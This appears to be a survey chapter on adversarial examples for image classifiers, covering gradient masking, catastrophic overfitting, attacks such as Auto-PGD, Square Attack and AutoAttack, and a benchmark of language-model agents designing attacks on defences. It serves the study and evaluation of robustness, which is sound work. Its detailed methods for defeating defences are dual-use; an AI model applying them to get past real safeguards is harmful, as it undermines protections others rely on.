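Defensive distillation and high-temperature training flatten a network's outputs, whereas training on FGSM examples can make FGSM fail even though the loss around each image stays steep. The attack used in training follows the network's gradients, so training can lower the training loss either by making the network robust or by making those gradients misleading.

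### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found an early sign of a problem when they trained an ImageNet network on FGSM examples. An attack should not make images easier to classify, but the network classified 76.6% of unmodified images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM examples that changed each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and its single step produces a simple pattern that a network can learn to recognise. The clearest case is logistic regression with labels of 1 and −1, where the perturbation is −ε · y · sign(w). Apart from clipping, every image of a class gets the same pattern, so the pattern reveals the label. Patterns from a deep network vary more, but evidently they still reveal the label.

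The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an attack that doesn't need the true label, or an iterative one, whose perturbations are less predictable. They therefore advised against testing robustness with ordinary FGSM and suggested computing the loss for the predicted class instead. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network fits the same pattern, since it did better on FGSM examples than on unmodified images. The leak is easy to miss on MNIST, where it affected at most 79 of 10,000 test digits in the adversarially trained network from the original FGSM paper. The attack made that network misclassify far more digits than this.

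Hiding the label did not make the network robust. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on examples made with a single step towards the least likely class, its accuracy under that attack was 74.5% with a perturbation budget of 8. Under the iterative version, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

### Two solutions to the same training problem

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. One-step training replaces the inner maximum in the min-max formula with the loss at the point the one-step attack reaches. That loss is low if the network is robust throughout the ball, but also if the loss curves so sharply near the image that the attack ends up far from the worst point. A sufficiently flexible network can reach either solution, and the training loss can be equally low for both.

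An example with one input value and two classes shows how this masking by curvature works. Suppose the attacker can change the value by an amount δ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is as follows:

| δ | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.15 | −0.2 |

The margin changes linearly between these points. It falls by 15 per unit of δ everywhere except within 0.01 of the original value, where it rises by 15. The classifier errs once δ exceeds about 0.087, but the gradient at δ = 0 points the other way, so FGSM moves to −0.1, where the margin is more than twice its starting value. The slope is as steep at the original value as anywhere else, and with two classes, rescaling the logits doesn't change its sign. PGD with small steps from δ = 0 also fails because it gets stuck near −0.01.

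Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of masking in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class steps. They compared it with an undefended network of the same design, Inception v3:

- The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Even 0.13 is low, although two unrelated perturbations of images this size would typically have a similarity of only about 0.002.
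- The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the undefended network, and 7% on the trained one.
- The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17. A loss that had become flat near the images would have shortened it.

Transfer attacks confirmed that the network still had adversarial examples. With a budget of 16/256, a one-step white-box attack on the trained network gave an error rate of 26.6%, 4.6 points above the rate on unmodified images. Perturbations computed on an undefended Inception v4 gave an error rate of 36.3%. The white-box attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 9.7% of the images.

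Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They gave an undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the undefended Inception v3. If the trained network had only learned to resist a strong attack, its perturbations should have remained effective against undefended networks. Label leaking can't explain the result either, because the least-likely-class attack doesn't use the true label.

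### A random first step

If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can step away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues changed every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then used the other half for a signed gradient step. In the one-dimensional example, this succeeds half the time. If the random step goes to 0.05, the gradient step reaches 0.1 and causes an error, but if it goes to −0.05, the gradient step returns to zero.

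These are the error rates on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/256:

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

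On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than one along the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The gradients of the trained Inception ResNet v2 were not worse than random, but they were clearly misleading too.

Adding the random step to the training attack didn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy under the randomised attack but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

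### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of the training perturbations on other networks. For each batch, it generates adversarial examples using either the current network or one of several fixed, already trained networks. Changes to the current network cannot weaken perturbations computed on a fixed one.

They tested the resulting networks with attacks transferred from networks that had played no part in training. The last column gives the error rate under the most effective of 20 transferred attacks:

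| Inception ResNet v2 | Unmodified images | White-box, one step | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| One-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training worsened the white-box result and improved the transfer result, as expected if it reduced gradient masking. The one-step attack also reached 14% of the best known loss, up from 8% after ordinary one-step training.

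The method did well against the transfer attacks it was designed for. The Inception ResNet v2 network came first among 70 entries in the first round of a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, with 95.3% accuracy on images chosen to be easy. The team then released the network, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. However, entries with good average accuracy could still fail badly against particular attacks. The final winner, which used a different denoising technique, fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The best worst-case result, 53.6%, came from an entry that randomly altered images before feeding them to the released network.

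Ensemble training makes transfer attacks harder, but it does not make the network robust in the worst case. Tramèr and colleagues report that white-box attacks, whether iterative or with a random first step, worked about as well as they had after ordinary one-step training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because PGD training takes several times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work after all with their randomly started version of FGSM, using a step of 1.25 times the budget and clipping the result back to the ball. Their CIFAR-10 networks faced 50 steps of PGD with 10 restarts and a budget of 8/255:

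| Training attack | Unmodified images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with the 10/255 step took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD training on similar hardware with the same speed-ups. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues also used exact verification to prove that a small network trained with randomly started FGSM was robust. Its worst-case accuracy was 96.8% at a budget of 0.1, close to the 97.53% measured with PGD.

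The zeros in the table result from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes fairly robust, then loses nearly all of its robustness within about one epoch (one pass through the training data). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded such a collapse on CIFAR-10 around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look suddenly more robust.

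Before the collapse, FGSM approximated PGD well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. During the collapse, gradient alignment, which is the cosine between the gradients at the image and at a random point in the ball around it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

### Why the random start helps, and when it stops helping

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start works by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, so the training examples never include smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after enlarging every pixel's change to the full budget. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety of that kind is evidently unnecessary.

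Their explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Some pixels start on the side opposite the step and don't reach the edge of the allowed range, so the typical change is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. Results from plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start support this. With early stopping, it gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

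A shorter step lets training work at larger budgets, but training still fails if the budget keeps growing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. Training with two steps of PGD also collapsed at larger budgets. The results were less consistent on ImageNet, where plain FGSM training did not collapse at a budget of 6/255 but the version with a random start did after three epochs.

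Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel-level noise, and its weights kept growing. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. This is good evidence that the filter was a cause in the tiny network, but they could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

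Their remedy, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss as a penalty. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the training images also increases alignment, while three other common ways of altering them do not.

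### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has looked for the cause of the collapse in what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, though this loss could as easily be a consequence of the collapse as its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers a particular answer. It reports patterns that distinguish the classes and work across images, a finding that closely resembles label leaking. Its remedies include fine-tuning the affected weights and penalising unusually large ones.

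Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in much finer detail. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, less than an epoch, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then moved the weights gradually from this average to those of the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%.

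Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that hardly affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy under the training attack doubled. A change that large should normally lower the training loss, as Tramèr and colleagues' argument implies.

Pan also suggests that larger margins can saturate the loss and stall attacks with few steps. If so, the collapse is partly a case of flat outputs. Saturation alone would not explain why gradient alignment falls to 0.05, since that measure ignores the gradient's length. A collapsed network may well have both flat outputs and poorly aligned gradients.

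The proposed fix is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than a set amount. Pan applied it to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and adversarial images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none did with them, and accuracy under AutoAttack was then 50.45%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average also drifts.

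A check for the collapse also relies on an attack that can detect it. In Pan's experiments, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network lost its robustness, so a check with that attack would have missed the collapse.

### When multi-step training does the same

Ten steps are not always enough either. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found gradient masking in some networks trained with TRADES, which uses a multi-step attack. TRADES minimises

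J(x, y) + β · max over allowed δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where J is the cross-entropy loss, f gives the network's probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A higher β gives more weight to robustness.

Two CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in their random seed gave these accuracies with a budget of 8/255:

| Run | Unmodified images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
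|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. The unstable network scores better on unmodified images and under PGD, so a researcher choosing between the two networks on those results would pick the one that is about half as robust.

Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. They trained ten CIFAR-100 networks at each of several settings, with a learning rate of 0.1, and counted the unstable ones:

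| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem for β = 3 with batches of 128, but not for β = 1. The number of classes also seemed to matter. With β = 3 and batches of 256, all three runs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, were unstable, but none of the six on CIFAR-10 was.

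In unstable runs, training accuracy on adversarial images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones, much as in label leaking. Li and colleagues blame the KL term, which resembles logit pairing. The KL term's gradient with respect to the weights spiked when the trouble began, while the cross-entropy term's gradient stayed fairly stable. But masking was most common when β gave the KL term the least weight, so the term can't be the whole explanation. With a low β, giving up clean accuracy for robustness may reduce the loss less.

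Some unstable runs recovered on their own after an unusually large training update, which suggested a remedy. After each epoch, Li and colleagues measure how much further the loss could rise within the ball if it were linear at the point where PGD stopped. If the value is high, PGD has not reached a maximum, and they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They never choose a network with a high value as the final model.

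On the seeds that had been unstable, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, as expected if gradient masking had inflated the earlier figure. The check works for masking caused by curvature but would miss a saturated network, because the measure is also zero when the gradient is zero.

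## Attacks that still work when the loss is flat

An attacker who suspects the loss is misleading can change the loss, target a particular class, start from a different point, or stop using gradients. Each change helps against a different fault.

### From cross-entropy to the margin

When the gradient has rounded to zero, dividing the logits by a constant restores it, but the attacker has to find a suitable constant. In the three-class example at a logit scale of 100, FGSM succeeds after dividing by 100, but dividing by 10,000 makes the scale too small and FGSM moves to the wrong corner.

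Carlini and Wagner's margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, which is the margin with its sign reversed. It leaves out the softmax, so it can't saturate. Croce and Hein point out that if an adversarial example exists within the budget, the maximum margin loss there is positive, so a perfect search for the maximum would find one. Maximizing cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this, since at a scale of 0.01 it is highest at a corner where the classifier is right.

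At the starting point of the example, class a is the strongest wrong class. The gradient of the margin loss is s · (5, −2), so the signed step is (+, −) for any scale s. Only rounding can interfere with this step. At s = 10⁻⁵⁰, a computer using 32-bit numbers would store all three logits as zero.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein removed even this dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

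DLR = −(z_y − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where j runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by s multiplies both differences by s, which cancels. The loss therefore has the same value and the same gradient at every logit scale.

In the example, the true logit is 0, class a comes second and class b third. Near the starting point, the loss is

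DLR = z_a / (−z_b) = (−3 + 5x₁ − 2x₂) / (4 + x₁ − 3x₂).

At (0, 0) this is −3/4. By the quotient rule, its gradient there is (4 · (5, −2) + 3 · (1, −3)) / 16 = (23/16, −17/16), so the step is (+, −). These are the three losses at the starting point, with the FGSM step that each one gives:

| Logit scale | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.075, (+, +) | −0.03, (+, −) | −0.75, (+, −) |
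| 1 | 0.066, (+, −) | −3, (+, −) | −0.75, (+, −) |
| 100 | 0, no step | −300, (+, −) | −0.75, (+, −) |

The margin loss works as well as DLR here because signed steps ignore the length of the gradient. Any advantage of DLR in practice probably comes from its denominator, which also changes the gradient's direction. The denominator favours points where the true class and its closest rival have nearly equal scores, both well above the third class.

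Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published models trained for robustness under the max-norm. With their own version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for DLR. On individual models, robust accuracy under the margin loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR and never more than 5 points lower.

### One target at a time

The margin and DLR losses both target whichever wrong class is currently strongest, even though the attack may be unable to make that class beat the true one. In the three-class example, an attack that starts from a random point in the allowed square has about a 34% chance of starting where class b is stronger than class a. From there, both losses lead to (−0.5, 0.5), where b still trails the true class by 2.

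A targeted attack on class a maximises z_a − z_y instead. The gradient of this difference is a multiple of (5, −2) everywhere, so the attack reaches the adversarial corner from any starting point. MultiTargeted runs one such attack for each wrong class, which also prevents the averaging over wrong classes that makes cross-entropy fail at low logit scales. A full round on a 1,000-class classifier therefore takes 999 runs.

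Croce and Hein limit the cost by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the original image. Their targeted version of DLR needs a different denominator. If the target t ranked third, the original formula would divide z_y − z_t by itself, so the loss would be stuck at −1 and have no gradient. The targeted loss is therefore

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

which requires at least four classes.

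On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 model with 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The targeted attack had a slight advantage, with nine runs per image against five, but four extra runs are unlikely to explain a 12-point difference. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine models, though never by more than 1.5 points.

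### Better starting points and step sizes

Random restarts help when PGD gets stuck in some parts of the ball but not others. They are inefficient for images because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

Diversified starts instead use gradients to choose the starting points. The attacker gives each logit a random weight, takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and begins the real attack from there. Different weights lead to different parts of the ball, and the outputs differ much more between these points than between random ones. Attacks from such points broke Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network. The method still needs a usable gradient of the logits at the image, so it would not help where the logits themselves are flat.

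Auto-PGD, by Croce and Hein, explores the ball by starting with very large steps. The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the whole range of each pixel. Each update combines three quarters of the usual PGD move with a quarter of the previous change in position. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves the step size if either of these holds:

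- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, it continues from the best point so far. The second condition stops the cycles that trap ordinary PGD.

In the one-dimensional example, where δ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, PGD with a fixed step of 0.4 jumps over the adversarial examples forever. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 1. Without its momentum term, it bounces between the ends of the range until the step halves to 0.5, then bounces between 0 and 0.5. When the step halves again to 0.25, the next move from 0 reaches the maximum loss, 1.25.

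Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, and on 35 with DLR. The models on which it did worse were mostly ones with gradient masking, where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. Large steps probably helped by carrying the attack past the misleading region around the image.

### Attacks that use only the outputs

If the gradients themselves are useless, an attacker can feed altered images to the classifier and compare the outputs. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates a gradient this way. It draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, then computes

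v · (L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / (2c)

for some loss L and a small distance c. It averages the result over many draws of v and takes a PGD step in the estimated direction. Each draw needs only two evaluations of the classifier. Testing the pixels one at a time would need 6,144 for a small colour picture, but a single SPSA estimate is very noisy because it tests all 3,072 values at once.

SPSA can find a useful direction from a plateau if c is large enough to reach past the edge. In the earlier plateau example, the margin starts to fall only after the input rises by 0.1. Suppose lowering the input leaves the margin at 1. With c = 0.12, SPSA compares a margin of 0.6 with a margin of 1 and correctly raises the input. With c = 0.05, both margins are 1, so the estimate is zero, like the true gradient.

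Square Attack uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random square in the image, moves the pixels inside it to the edge of the perturbation budget, and keeps the change if it increases the classifier's loss. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds.

These attacks still depend on outputs that vary, so they can fail when the probabilities are saturated, as the word-ranking attacks on text classifiers did. An evaluator with access to the logits can compare logit margins instead.

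The guided attack of Naseer and colleagues still uses gradients, but it also uses a second network. They argue that transferring perturbations from that network works less well because the perturbations contain noise specific to its weights. Their attack instead uses the second network's outputs to rescale the target's logits and steer the target's outputs in a useful direction. They report that it performs about as well as AutoAttack with much less computation.

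### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks, so that a defence has to withstand all of them. Croce and Hein chose the settings in advance, because researchers who tune the attacks on their own defences often tune them badly. The standard version consists of:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, Croce and Hein's earlier attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It also aims at nine classes.
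- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the other model, their figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. In the worst case, an MNIST model had a reported robust accuracy of 64.25%, and AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

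The four attacks failed on different models, as these CIFAR-10 results show:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
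| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so its output jumps as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while Square Attack did better than the other three attacks. On the PGD-trained network, whose gradients are informative, Square Attack was the weakest of the four. Across all the models, Auto-PGD on targeted DLR was always less than 12 points worse than the best single attack, while Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse.

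Classifiers with random components can give different answers for the same image, so attacks on them average over repeated runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Their version of Square Attack accepted a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 evaluations. In all nine tests of such defences, robust accuracy was lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

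### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry under a max-norm budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unmodified images. It dates from 2024 and used 300 million synthetic training images. The 2017 training method of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, and an undefended network had zero. The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard was 42.66%.

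The best CIFAR-10 network is from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They predict that robustness will level off at about 90% however large the network is. From a small test, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some of these no longer show the original class. If so, the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct answer is wrong for a noticeable share of images, at least when the change comes from a strong attack.

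Some entries show that AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse adds a step to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Added to the best CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Because this step disrupts the gradients, evaluators then used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged but replaces the step with a smoother one when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

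A defence that adds a block based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the evaluation also included perturbations transferred from the network the defence was built on. For the k-winners-take-all network, 30 restarts of Square Attack together with Auto-PGD lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench invites researchers to submit stronger attacks like these, but an entry may keep an inflated score until someone designs one.

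### A small front end that misleads AutoAttack

A defence can make AutoAttack's gradient attacks fail even when none of its components obviously breaks gradients. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which passes the input around the other layers and normally helps gradients flow. They trained only the front end, using PGD examples, for at most one epoch and at a learning rate of around one millionth.

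The front end hardly changes the image, so the combined network should be about as vulnerable as the classifier alone. But a small change to the image can change the gradient a lot. For example, an artificial front end that turns an input x into x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never moves the input by more than 0.001. Its slope, however, is 1 + 10 · cos(10,000x), which is negative at about 47% of points. At those points, the gradient of the combined network has the wrong sign.

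Boytsov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 500 images with a budget of 8/255. They also formed ensembles of three networks and picked one at random each time the attack asked for an output or a gradient:

| Network | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone | Estimated gradients | Front end bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | – | 1% | 3% | – |
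| With front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | – | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 70% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The AutoAttack figure for the single network covers only the gradient attacks, while the ensemble's figure includes Square Attack. The column of estimated gradients reports PGD using gradients estimated from differences between outputs, a method similar to SPSA except that it changes one block of input values at a time.

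The last column shows that the single network is not robust. Because the front end returns almost the same image it receives, an attacker can compute the gradient of the classifier alone and use it in a PGD attack on the whole network. This simple form of BPDA made the single network misclassify every image. Square Attack also revealed the weakness, so the full version of AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, would have revealed it too.

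Randomisation blocked Square Attack, which decides whether to keep a change by comparing two outputs. In a random ensemble, these may come from different networks. Suppose the margins of three networks on an image are 3, 2 and 1, and a change lowers each by 0.1. If the attack draws a network separately for each output, the margin appears to fall in only six of the nine possible pairs. A change that raises every margin by 0.1 appears to lower it in three of the nine. If the attack stores its best result so far, one draw of the weakest network can also make it reject useful changes for a long time.

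Estimated gradients have a similar problem, since dividing the difference between two networks' outputs by a small distance makes that difference look like a steep slope. Averaging over many evaluations reduces the noise, but the attack then needs many more queries.

Randomisation alone did not stop PGD, which cut the accuracy of the ensemble without front ends to 2%. Its three networks had the same architecture, and PGD found input changes that fooled all of them. Boytsov and colleagues also built ensembles from three different architectures, using adversarial training and no front ends. The least robust of these was 64% accurate under ordinary PGD and 29% accurate under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can therefore work against random ensembles as long as the gradients are informative. In the front-end ensembles, masking weakened the gradient attacks, and randomness weakened the attacks that don't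 use gradients.

In their most extreme case, Boytsov and colleagues combined three adversarially trained classifiers (with a budget of 2/255), each with a front-end network. The ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack, but 18.2% under attacks transferred from the classifiers without their front ends. The first figure is far above anything on the RobustBench leaderboard, although RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models like this one. Someone who runs AutoAttack privately on such an ensemble gets only what Boytsov and colleagues call an easy-to-miss warning, which points to a version for randomised defences that contains only gradient attacks.

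### Can language models design the attack?

Designing an attack for a particular defence takes expert time, so researchers want to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language-model agents can do this. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simpler ones from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unmodified images.

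The agents worked in four stages. They had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and extend the attack to PGD. The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and these are the numbers of defences, out of 51, for which it completed each stage:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Defence runs correctly | 31 |
| Gradients available | 22 |
| FGSM works | 13 |
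| PGD works | 11 |

At the second stage, the usual obstacle was a component with no straightforward differentiable version. In one case, the agent gave such a component a replacement gradient that just returned the sum of the pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the published defences and 54% of the course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but fewer of the published defences. Some failures had little to do with how robust the defence was. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

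These scores are from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because much stronger models have come out since. The benchmark covers only image classifiers, but in October 2025 researchers reported that adaptive attacks had also overturned published results for language-model defences.

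## Tests for gradient masking and their limits

By 2018, researchers usually tested new defences with an iterative attack such as PGD, but many still overestimated how robust the defences were. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

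### Three ways to break a gradient by design

Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the design of a defence, as opposed to masking that a network learns during training. They found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next, because the defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image.
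- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence feeds an image through a network many times in a row. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the passes, so 100 passes with a slope of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and 100 with a slope of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷.

These are the seven methods, with the accuracy that remained after the new attacks. The benchmarks and budgets differ, so the figures are not a ranking:

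| Method | What it does to the image or network | Gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distances to its neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
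| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel either leaves this code unchanged or flips a digit, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA, which replaces the encoding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% in the original evaluation to zero. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, well below what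 the same training achieves without the encoding. The attack used in training was too weak to make the network robust to a stronger one.

The paper on random resizing tested its defence with an attack computed over a small, fixed set of random patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. It dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

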